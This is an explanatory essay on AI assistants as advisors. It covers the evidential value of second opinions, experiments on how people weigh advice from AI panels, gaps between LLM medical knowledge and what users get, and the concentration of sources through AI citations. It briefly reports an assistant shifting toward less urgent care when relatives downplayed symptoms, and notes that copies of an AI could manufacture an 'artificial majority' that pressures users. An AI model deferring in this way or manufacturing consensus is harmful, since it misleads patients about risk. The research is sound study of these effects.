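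Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges a chick's sex from its head movements and is right 90 percent of the time. Millions of other people all judge by the way the chick struts, and this method is also right 90 percent of the time. Nobody ever misapplies either method. Dawn says a particular chick is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because the millions were always going to agree with one another. None of them copied anyone, so whether one opinion caused another can't be what matters.

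In Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. The dependent opinion then adds no evidence. The account also accommodates Lackey's cases. If Chad sometimes corrects Beth, he might have disagreed with her, so his agreement counts as evidence. If he merely vetted her, only his good opinion of her counts, and it would be just as informative if he had missed the exam.

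Barnett's account seems stronger, and it fits Goldman's analysis, on which agreement counts only if the second advisor might have caught a mistake. Suppose a friend asks the same assistant the knee patient's question and gets the same advice. The patient learns almost nothing about her knee from this, though it would help her to hear that the assistant had been right about the friend's shoulder.

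### Documents the assistant may have used

Assistants often refer users to a guideline they have already drawn on for their advice. Agreement between the two is then poor evidence that the advice is right, because any mistake in the guideline is probably in the advice too. Reading the guideline can still help, however. Barnett notes that an original document can be worth having even if one already has a photocopy, though a photocopy adds nothing to the original.

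Suppose a guideline gives the right answer for 94 percent of patients like the one with the torn cartilage. Her assistant relies on it entirely but misreports it 5 percent of the time, so it is right about 90 percent of the time. If she reads the guideline correctly and follows it, she will be right 94 percent of the time, and what the assistant said no longer matters. She has corrected the assistant's misreports but none of the guideline's errors. To find those, she would need evidence the guideline wasn't based on, such as a later trial or an examination of her knee.

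How much a document adds, then, depends largely on whether the assistant has already read it. A guideline that came out after its training, and that it hasn't looked up, could change its advice.

### Second opinions from doctors

Doctors often disagree. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) examined the records of 286 patients whom primary-care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic in the United States in 2009 and 2010. According to Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients*, the final diagnosis differed completely from the original for 21 percent of them, refined it for 66 percent, and confirmed it for 12 percent.

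Clinicians tend to make such referrals when a problem is ambiguous or they can't identify it, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary diagnosis is wrong. Among patients who sought a second opinion themselves, studies in the review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* found a changed diagnosis in 13 to 15 percent of cases and a confirmed one in 50 to 57 percent. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 26 of the 173 patients had a diagnosis to begin with, and the second opinion gave 2 of them a new one. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* covered 120 cancer cases, and in 13 of them a changed diagnosis led to a meaningful change in treatment.

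Doctors may disagree more about what to do than about what is wrong. In a lung cancer study covered by the review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, second opinions differed on 9 percent of diagnoses but on 37 percent of treatment advice. The closest comparison to the knee patient is spinal surgery. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, an orthopaedic surgeon and a physiatrist (a rehabilitation doctor) jointly reassessed 485 patients who had already seen a surgeon. They agreed with the original diagnosis for 53 percent. According to the review *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, they agreed that surgery was needed for 143 of 425 patients, or 34 percent. Another study in that review found 96 percent agreement on diagnosis, so agreement on diagnosis evidently varies a great deal with the patients and doctors involved.

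The two opinions on spinal surgery agreed in only 34 percent of cases, so the second was far from predictable. If surgery was either right or wrong for each patient, one opinion was wrong in each of the other 66 percent of cases, and the two must have been wrong at least 33 percent of the time on average. The disagreement doesn't show which opinion was wrong more often, so it gives a patient reason to look further, not simply to adopt the later one.

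None of these studies compared doctors with an AI assistant, so they don't show how often a surgeon would repeat the assistant's mistakes. A surgeon who learned from the same literature will make some of the same ones. But the surgeon can examine the knee, and in the earlier example 8 of the assistant's 10 mistakes were on questions that required an examination. Another AI assistant would lack the same information.

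This advantage shrinks if the surgeon consults the same assistant. Suppose he starts from the assistant's recommendation, catches half of its mistakes and never changes a correct answer. Out of 100 cases, he and the assistant agree on 95 and are right on 90 of those. His agreement raises the patient's confidence from 90 percent to about 95, slightly more than the rival assistant's agreement did. If he only repeats the assistant's advice, her confidence stays at 90 percent.

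How close real doctors come to catching half is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians have trouble telling good AI advice from bad, which suggests that some would catch fewer. *Three Ceilings* does not assume that experts who use AI will all make the same errors, because Gorecki and Hardt found in 2025 that models still differ in practice. The patient can ask her surgeon whether he looked at an AI's recommendation before or after examining her knee, and what he found that the AI could not have known.

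## What people do with advice from several sources

Suppose the surgeon examines the knee patient before hearing the assistant's recommendation, and reaches a different conclusion. In the earlier arithmetic, we assumed that the patient would then follow the better advisor, or get a scan if it was worth the expense. Real people are less consistent, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how they respond to conflicting advice.

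### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard method is called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, hears an advisor's answer and then gives a final answer. The change between the judge's two answers shows how much weight she gave the advice. If the knee patient guesses that she will need 4 weeks to recover, the surgeon says 12, and she settles on 6, she has moved 2 of the 8 weeks between their estimates, which gives his advice a weight of 25 percent.

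People usually adjust their opinions too little in response to advice, which Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called egocentric discounting in 2000. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reviews this research. People can tell good advice from bad to some extent, and they use the good advice more. But they heavily discount advice that is far from their own opinion, which is often the advice they most need when the advisor knows much more than they do.

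People who hear several opinions also tend to pick one instead of combining them. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found in 2006 that many people expect the average of two estimates to be only about as accurate as a typical one of the two. Suppose the patient will need 10 weeks. If the surgeon says 7 and a physiotherapist says 12, they are off by 3 weeks and 2 weeks, but their average of 9.5 is off by only half a week. If they say 7 and 8, their average is off by 2.5 weeks, halfway between their errors. So averaging never does worse than the typical advisor, and it does better when the estimates fall on either side of the truth. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, note that people who choose among opinions rarely beat a simple average.

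However, the patient can't average "operate" and "don't operate". The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no question is a majority vote, which can do worse than following the best advisor. So choosing one expert is a mistake mainly when she can't tell which expert is better.

### Panels of AI advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba used the judge-advisor method to test advice from several AI systems at once. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform and gave each person 50 cases of one task. Some guessed from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Others guessed whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. After making a first guess, each participant read verdicts from one, three or five AI advisors and then gave a final answer. The advisors were simple statistical models,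 and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each advisor was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 percent, while the participants' first guesses were right 64 percent of the time.

Participants were more accurate with three advisors than with one on two of the tasks. Their mean final accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on income, and their median rose from 64 to 68 percent on dating. On reoffending, the number of advisors made no significant difference. Participants with five advisors did not do significantly better than those with one on any task. If the advisors' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. The models had learned from the same data, so the real majorities were probably less accurate, but that alone doesn't explain why participants did no better with five advisors than with three.

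The table shows, for each way the panels split, how often participants who had first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Panel's verdicts | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A rough calculation shows how often they should have switched. Suppose a participant who is right 64 percent of the time disagrees with a panel whose members are each right 70 percent of the time, and that all their errors are independent. If the majority leads by *m* votes, the odds that it is right are

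(0.7 ÷ 0.3)*ᵐ* × (0.36 ÷ 0.64).

A majority that leads by three votes has an 88 percent chance of being right, and one that leads by a single vote has a 57 percent chance. Only the lead matters, so a 4-to-1 verdict is as strong as a 3-to-0 verdict. Yet on every task, participants switched less often after a 4-to-1 verdict than after a 3-to-0 verdict. Different people saw the two kinds of panel, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that participants gave a lone dissenter too much weight.

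Tsuchiya and Baba are more worried about unanimous panels. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisors were wrong, compared with 60 percent when two of the three were wrong. Some participants said they had felt pushed, with one writing that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring," and others said they had simply counted votes. Tsuchiya and Baba call this conformity a double-edged sword because unanimous panels were also usually right. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90 percent of the time when all three advisors gave it, compared with 46 percent when the panel was split. By the calculation above, switching to a unanimous panel's answer was nearly always sensible.

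Trusting unanimous advice stops being sensible when agreement is easy to produce. Assistants that share the same errors will often agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers point out that someone could run many copies of an AI system to create an "artificial majority". A user who has learned to trust unanimity would then follow the advice for no good reason.

A 3-to-2 verdict was the least useful. Participants' answers didn't improve significantly on any task, and on two tasks they became less confident. Participants who saw a 2-to-1 verdict improved on all three tasks, so the one-vote lead alone doesn't explain the result, even though such a lead would help a perfect reasoner only a little. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute it to confusion from too much conflicting information, which seems plausible. The knee patient might therefore do better to ask two more advisors instead of four more.

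The researchers also gave some of the three-member panels human faces, names and a chatty tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the panel, although one participant said the third agent, William, "felt a bit pushy".

### A second opinion on every question

In the earlier experiments by Lu and colleagues, participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model gave the main recommendation, which was right for 15 of the reviews, and participants saw at most one other opinion. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another crowd worker's judgment on every review.

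A second opinion made people follow the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the second opinions came from the crowd workers who agreed with the AI most, participants accepted about 12 percent fewer of its wrong answers but rejected about 6 percent more of its right ones. If both figures are percentage points, that is about 3 correct answers gained and 4.6 lost per 100 reviews. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in overall accuracy.

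With these figures, a second opinion on every question helps only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, then in every 100 questions they would correct about 1 of its mistakes and abandon 5 to 6 of its correct answers. This supports the single-advisor argument that a weaker second opinion can do harm.

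Some of these second opinions were unreliable. The agreement rates imply that the crowd workers who agreed with the AI most were right on about 72 percent of the reviews, while those who agreed least were right on about 42 percent, worse than a coin toss. Participants had no way of knowing this, and their reliance on the AI fell most when they saw opinions from the workers who were wrong most often. An assistant that sends a user to a source without saying how reliable it is could cause the same problem.

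In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinion came from another AI model. The opinions themselves were the same, and the label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than in the group that saw none.

Lu and colleagues then offered the second opinion only on request. Nearly two-thirds of participants given this option never used it. Those who did asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. The researchers compared 31 people who had asked for opinions from the better crowd workers with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked accepted 47 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61 percent in the other group, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73 percent,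 compared with 69 percent, but this difference could be due to chance. As before, opinions from the weakest workers were a problem, and the 44 people who asked for them rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

Offering a second opinion on request, from a source about as good as the first, looks more promising than showing one every time. The evidence is thin, because people chose whether to ask. Leaving second opinions entirely to users also has a drawback, since most of them didn't ask for one.

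### Disagreement inside a single answer

An assistant can also reveal disagreement within its own answer, for example by telling the knee patient that her symptoms point towards surgery but her scan doesn't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by asking 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system. Everyone saw the system's overall verdict, and half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

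| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Parts agree: people follow correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Parts agree: people reject wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Parts disagree: people follow correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Parts disagree: people reject wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the parts made people follow the system more often when the parts agreed, even if the system was wrong, but had almost no effect when they disagreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and their agreement did not indicate whether this particular advice was right. Participants had no feedback from which to learn this, and agreement might be more informative in everyday use than it was here.

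With the film reviews, by contrast, a disagreeing opinion made people doubt the AI, while an agreeing one didn't make them trust it more. One possible reason is that the disagreement came from outside the AI. In the car experiment, the system had already taken both parts into account before reaching a verdict, so participants may have thought it had settled the matter. If so, a sentence in the assistant's answer about evidence on the other side won't have the same effect as a surgeon who says no.

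Explanations helped a little more. People who saw them followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for people who didn't, and they rejected wrong advice about as often. But anyone who followed the system every time would have judged 75 percent of the cars correctly, while the four groups in the experiment averaged between 61.8 and 66.9 percent. When people overruled the system, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

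### Who loses trust after a correction

A second source that catches a mistake can also affect whom the user trusts afterwards. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student choosing courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor failed to notice that a course was invalid. Either he found the mistake later in a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, at his request or automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

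Participants still trusted the advisor less when he had made a mistake. Without any AI, they rated his trustworthiness at 64 out of 100 if he had made a mistake and 85 if he hadn't. When he had asked the AI to check, the ratings were 67 and 83. Participants were also less willing to use him again after a mistake. They trusted the AI no more when it had caught a mistake than when there had been none to catch. The AI was never wrong in the experiment, so they had little chance to learn how good it was.

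If the knee patient's assistant points out an error by her surgeon, she may trust the surgeon less without becoming more willing to rely on the assistant. The reverse case may matter more for referrals. An assistant that sends her to a surgeon who corrects it has helped her, but if she reacts as these participants did, she will mostly remember that the assistant was wrong. The experiment didn't test this, and people may judge a machine's mistakes differently from a person's.

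### Good advice that users don't use

The experiments described so far gave everyone the same advice. In ordinary use, people have to describe their problem first, and much can go wrong before they consult a second source. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

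When given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, worse than people using their normal sources. The models alone chose the right care 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than people using their normal sources.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, well below their score when given the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user didn't name one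 at the end in about half of the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. Of the conditions on users' final lists, 38.7 percent were right, so users were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

These models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge in a model and what people get from it. They also cite research that found a similar problem among physicians. Those using a language model did only slightly better than those without one, and worse than the model alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

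For the knee patient, this weakens the case for just asking a second assistant. If she forgets to tell the first that her knee locks on the stairs, she will probably forget to tell the second, and both may make the same mistake. A surgeon or physiotherapist is more likely to ask about it, or to find out by bending the knee. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the usual tests miss this information-gathering stage because they start from a case that someone has already organized.

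The same paper describes another way one source can distort another's advice. In an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the system's advice on borderline cases changed much more often, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. If a patient tells her assistant that her sister thinks the knee is nothing serious, the assistant may simply repeat the sister's opinion.

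### Whether people follow referrals

A referral helps only if the user acts on it, and people rarely click on the sources that AI summaries cite. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 US adults over nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent when it didn't. They clicked on a link in the summary itself in 1 percent of visits.

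Summaries may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading, so they may not account for the whole difference between 8 and 15 percent. Users also have less reason to follow a citation than a specific referral. Still, developers should expect very few users to check an assistant's answers through its citations.

People follow up with professionals far more often. In the KFF poll described earlier, most of those who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. This doesn't show how often people follow an assistant's advice to see a doctor, because many would have gone anyway. In a Gallup and West Health survey, reported in Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 59 percent of people who used AI for health information were doing research before a doctor's appointment.

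Others took the assistant's answer as a reason not to see a provider. The same survey suggests that about 14 million American adults skipped a visit after using AI. West Health (2026) puts the number who had used AI for health information or advice at over 66 million, so roughly one in five of them may have skipped a visit. Some presumably had nothing seriously wrong and avoided an unnecessary trip. Only 4 percent of users strongly trusted the accuracy of the health information they got from AI, so low trust evidently doesn't guarantee that people will check it.

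Among people with household incomes below $40,000 who use AI for health questions, 32 percent told KFF that the cost of care was a major reason they turned to AI, and 25 percent said the same about access to care. For them, a referral to a free clinic, a pharmacist or a telephone nurse line may be more useful than a referral to a specialist.

People don't check much online either. In a June 2026 poll, KFF found that 35 percent of those who got health information from social media consulted another online source at least most of the time, and 21 percent checked a health agency's website. KFF suggests they skip these checks because most of them feel able to tell true information from false.

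### How to present a second source

The experiments suggest that an assistant should offer one well-chosen source, with a reason to consult it, when its first answer is doubtful. Lu and colleagues suggest that a system could use its own confidence to decide when to show a second opinion. Users would then see fewer second opinions that dispute correct answers, and people who never ask for a second opinion would still get one when the system is unsure. But this works only if the assistant is less confident when it is wrong, which is uncertain because current models are overconfident.

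When sources disagree, people need help working through the disagreement, and a list of verdicts alone doesn't provide it. Lu and colleagues recommend giving the reasons behind the second opinion and telling users where each advisor tends to go wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest laying out the competing reasons side by side, though they warn that organizing them too neatly could hide a disagreement the user should see. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate parts of an answer only when they conflict, and explaining why they conflict instead of arguing for each part separately.

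The assistant could also make the second consultation easier. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* looks at whether a model asks the key questions first and produces a summary a clinician can use. For the knee patient, the assistant might ask whether her knee locks before recommending anything, then write a short note of her symptoms for the surgeon. The note should leave out the assistant's recommendation so the surgeon's opinion stays independent.

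## What happens when many people consult the same system

An assistant with millions of users gives similar advice to many people with the same injury. A referral that is good for each of them can have unintended effects when they all receive it.

Suppose four people with torn cartilage each read a different health website, then ask the same assistant, which refers them all to a fifth site. Each person now reads two sites instead of one. The *Herfindahl index*, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares of attention that each source receives. At first each site has a quarter of the readings, so the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. After the referrals, half of the eight readings are of the fifth site, so the index is 0.5² + 4 × 0.125², or about 0.31. Each person's reading has become more varied, but the group's has become more concentrated. If the fifth site contains a mistake,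 all four people will now see it.

This depends on where the assistant sends them. If it had referred each person to a site that one of the others was already reading, so that every site had two readers, the index would have stayed at 0.25. If it had sent them to four new sites, one each, the index would have fallen to 0.125.

### What online shops have learned about recommendations

Economists noticed this pattern in recommender systems, the software behind messages such as "customers who bought this also bought". In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argued that some common designs could draw shoppers towards hits and away from obscure products, although many people expected the reverse.

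Their simplest model has two products, white and black. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and each customer accepts the recommendation with probability *r*. The next customer therefore buys white with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* when white is ahead and *p*(1 − *r*) when it is behind.

If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.35, and white's share of sales eventually settles at one of them. It settles at 0.85 about 73 percent of the time. In the other 27 percent, black happens to sell more early on and the recommender keeps it ahead, even though most customers would have preferred white. On average, white's final share is about 0.30 away from an even split, compared with 0.20 without recommendations.

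Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 consumers choosing among 50 products, many of which they hadn't heard of at the start. One recommender suggested whatever was most popular among similar customers. Another did the same but gave lower rankings to products that were popular with everyone. The researchers measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales.

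| | Gini coefficient | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Most popular among similar customers | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Same, with popular products marked down | 0.74 | 1.83 |

In the last row, as with the four readers, individuals bought a wider range of products while total sales became more concentrated. People found products that were new to them, but they often found the same ones as everyone else.

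The design of the recommender made a large difference. A recommender that always suggested the median seller lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.61, while a list of the five best sellers raised it to 0.85. So if shoppers had previously relied on best-seller lists, even the ordinary recommenders would have spread sales more widely. Similarly, whether an assistant concentrates attention on fewer sources depends on how its users found sources before.

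Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran an experiment on a large retailer's Canadian website. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1,138,238 visitors to see recommendations based on what other people had viewed, on what they had bought, or no recommendations. Both kinds of recommendation made purchases more concentrated overall. The five largest of the retailer's narrow product categories took 14.5 percent of purchases among visitors who saw purchase-based recommendations, compared with 10.0 percent among those who saw none.

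The variety of products each person bought did not change consistently, partly because most buyers bought only one item. The pattern was clearest for films, where individuals bought a wider range of genres, yet the leading genre's share of purchases was 11 percentage points higher than without recommendations. Obscure products lost market share but sold more than before, because recommendations increased sales overall.

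Other researchers have found the opposite. Lee and Hosanagar's review includes a 2012 study in which Amazon's recommendations shifted demand towards niche products, and a 2010 study in which YouTube's recommendations made viewing more diverse overall. Lee and Hosanagar point out that such studies had no comparable group of people who saw no recommendations. The studies also covered different algorithms, and systems that match products by their characteristics, instead of by who bought them, seem more likely to spread sales out. An assistant that chose a guideline because it covered the knee patient's exact type of tear would resemble those systems, while one that picked from the top of a list of popular pages would be closer to the systems that concentrate sales.

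Recommendations may also affect what people do without them. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz reports signs that personalised recommendations on Spotify changed what users played in parts of the app that were not part of the experiment. If referrals work the same way, a patient sent to one health site for her knee might go straight back to it when her shoulder hurts.

### Which sources AI systems cite

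Citations are weaker than referrals, but they show which sources AI systems favour when answering many people's questions. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from real conversations with models that search the web. About 9 percent were to news outlets, distributed as follows.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News citations going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
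| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| News citations going to high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8 percent of OpenAI's news citations. Perplexity's top 20 outlets take a smaller share of its citations than Google's do, but Perplexity has a higher Gini coefficient because it also cites many outlets only once or twice. This can make the Gini coefficient misleading. If a system cites ten sites ten times each, the coefficient is 0. If it then cites ten more sites once each, the coefficient rises to 0.41, even though the system draws on more sources and the Herfindahl index falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

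Later audits beyond news also found wide differences between systems. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which covered ten Chinese and English platforms, the top 20 websites accounted for 20.5 to 70.8 percent of citations, depending on the platform. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8 percent of all citations, and 59.1 percent of the websites appeared only once. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the most-cited site accounted for 27.1 percent of the references in Baidu's Chinese overviews and 5.5 percent in Google's English ones.

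The platforms also favour different websites. The overlap Liu and colleagues measured is roughly what one would find if any two platforms shared 7 of their top 20 sites. This limits how far attention can concentrate, provided people use different assistants. But different sources may still produce similar answers. Li and colleagues found that Baidu and Google answered the same questions fairly similarly, even though any two of the settings they compared shared at most 3 or 4 percent of their cited sites. This similarity is reassuring if the answers are right, since accurate answers to a factual question should resemble one another.

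Researchers disagree about whether AI search concentrates citations more than ordinary search does. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that Google's AI answers linked more often to the 1,000 most-visited websites, and less often to obscure ones, than its ordinary results did. The AI answers were also less varied. But *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most AI search engines cited less popular sites than ordinary search did, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini drew on more sources outside the 10,000 most popular sites than Google's traditional search did. Ordinary search can also return the same site repeatedly. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Wikipedia appeared in Google's ordinary results for 81 percent of queries, while ChatGPT's search cited it for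 49 percent. The studies used different engines and questions, and together they don't show that AI search generally concentrates citations more than ordinary search.

However, citations may be the wrong measure of concentration, because Pew found that few people click on the sources in AI summaries, so most read only what the system wrote. People's use of assistants is much more concentrated than the assistants' citations. If each chatbot's share of use is proportional to the number of American adults who told Pew they use it, the Herfindahl index for chatbots is between 0.23 and 0.24, about what it would be if people divided their use equally among four chatbots. The index can't exceed the largest single share, so for the sites cited in Google's English overviews it is at most 0.055. The chatbot figure is only a rough guide, because Pew counted users rather than questions.

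### How a better advisor can leave everyone worse off

Computer scientists use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

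Patients compete for surgeons in a similar way. Suppose three surgeons, two good and one bad, each have one free appointment. Two patients want to book, and each can ask either her own family doctor or the assistant to rank the surgeons. A family doctor ranks the bad surgeon first 20 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 50 percent, and the two doctors' rankings are independent. The assistant ranks the bad surgeon first 10 percent of the time, second 40 percent and last 50 percent, but it gives both patients the same list. The order of the two good surgeons is random in every ranking. The table shows one patient's chance of getting a good surgeon.

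| | If she books first | If she books second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patients ask their own doctors | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| She asks the assistant, the other asks a doctor | 90% | 76% | 83% |
| She asks her doctor, the other asks the assistant | 80% | 68.5% | 74.25% |
| Both ask the assistant | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Each patient improves her chances by asking the assistant, whatever the other does. So both ask it, and each ends up with a 75 percent chance instead of the 76 percent they would have had if both had asked their own doctors. The patient who books second loses out because she has to take the surgeon ranked second on the shared list, whereas her own doctor would have judged the remaining surgeons independently.

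Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that two firms will both adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list. The other is that the firm that chooses second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

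The loss may be small. In one of their examples it is about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average payoff falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. If the shared algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains. In the surgeon example, if the assistant ranked the bad surgeon second only 30 percent of the time and last 60 percent of the time, each patient would have an 80 percent chance of getting a good one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk in such markets.

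The argument also requires that people compete for something scarce. A patient who follows the assistant's advice on whether to have surgery takes nothing away from anyone else. The model therefore applies to referrals to surgeons and physiotherapists, who have limited time, but not to referrals to a guideline that anyone can read.

An assistant could reduce the problem by reassessing the surgeons for the second patient. If its new ranking were as accurate as the first and independent of it, her chance of getting a good surgeon would rise from 60 to 73 percent. But a model that answers the same question twice tends to repeat its mistakes, so the new ranking would probably have to come from another source.

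### When the shared system changes or disappears

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. People who depend on one AI system face a similar risk if it suddenly becomes unavailable.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the episode that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A patient who relied on one of those models while her knee recovered would have lost access to it for almost three weeks. She could have switched to another company's assistant in minutes, but she would have had to explain her knee again, and she would not have known from experience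 how reliable the new assistant was.

For this purpose, a second assistant is useful even if it always agrees with the first. Shared errors make it a poor check on the first assistant's advice, but it can still serve as a backup unless both could fail at once, as two apps would if they ran on the same withdrawn model. A doctor who already knows the patient is a better backup, because an export order wouldn't affect the doctor. The assistant doesn't need to include a referral in every answer, but it could suggest once that she keep a summary of her symptoms and treatment outside the app.

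A system can also change for everyone while staying online. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025. Google's AI answered 1 percent of the Covid queries in the first year and 66 percent in the second. They attribute the increase to a change in company policy. People who searched for the same thing in both years would have gone from a list of websites to a single written answer without asking for it.

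### One accurate source or many poor ones

Supporters of the single-advisor view can reply that concentration is not a problem if the shared source is good. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same kind of tear, and whether they should have surgery depends on one medical fact. An assistant that is right 90 percent of the time tells them all the same thing, so on average 900 get the right answer. If they instead consult 1,000 separate advisors who are each right 70 percent of the time, about 700 do. Sending patients to worse advisors for the sake of variety would mean 200 fewer right answers on average.

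But the average of 900 comes from a 90 percent chance that all 1,000 are right and a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 are wrong. If all are wrong, nobody has tried the alternative, so doctors have no other patients' recovery to compare. With separate advisors, some patients would have had surgery and some wouldn't, and the difference in their recovery might eventually reveal the mistake. This is an advantage of variety, but it doesn't justify giving anyone worse advice. A clinical trial produces a more reliable comparison, and its participants have agreed to take part.

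The audits offer some support for the reply. OpenAI's news citations were the most concentrated in Yang's data and went most often to high-quality outlets. Allaham and Diakopoulos used software to check the cited pages they could retrieve for AI-written text, and it flagged about 16 percent. The 25 most-cited websites received almost a quarter of all citations but accounted for only 2.9 percent of the flagged pages. An assistant that spread its citations more widely might therefore send people to more machine-written text, which could be based on the sources they had already read.

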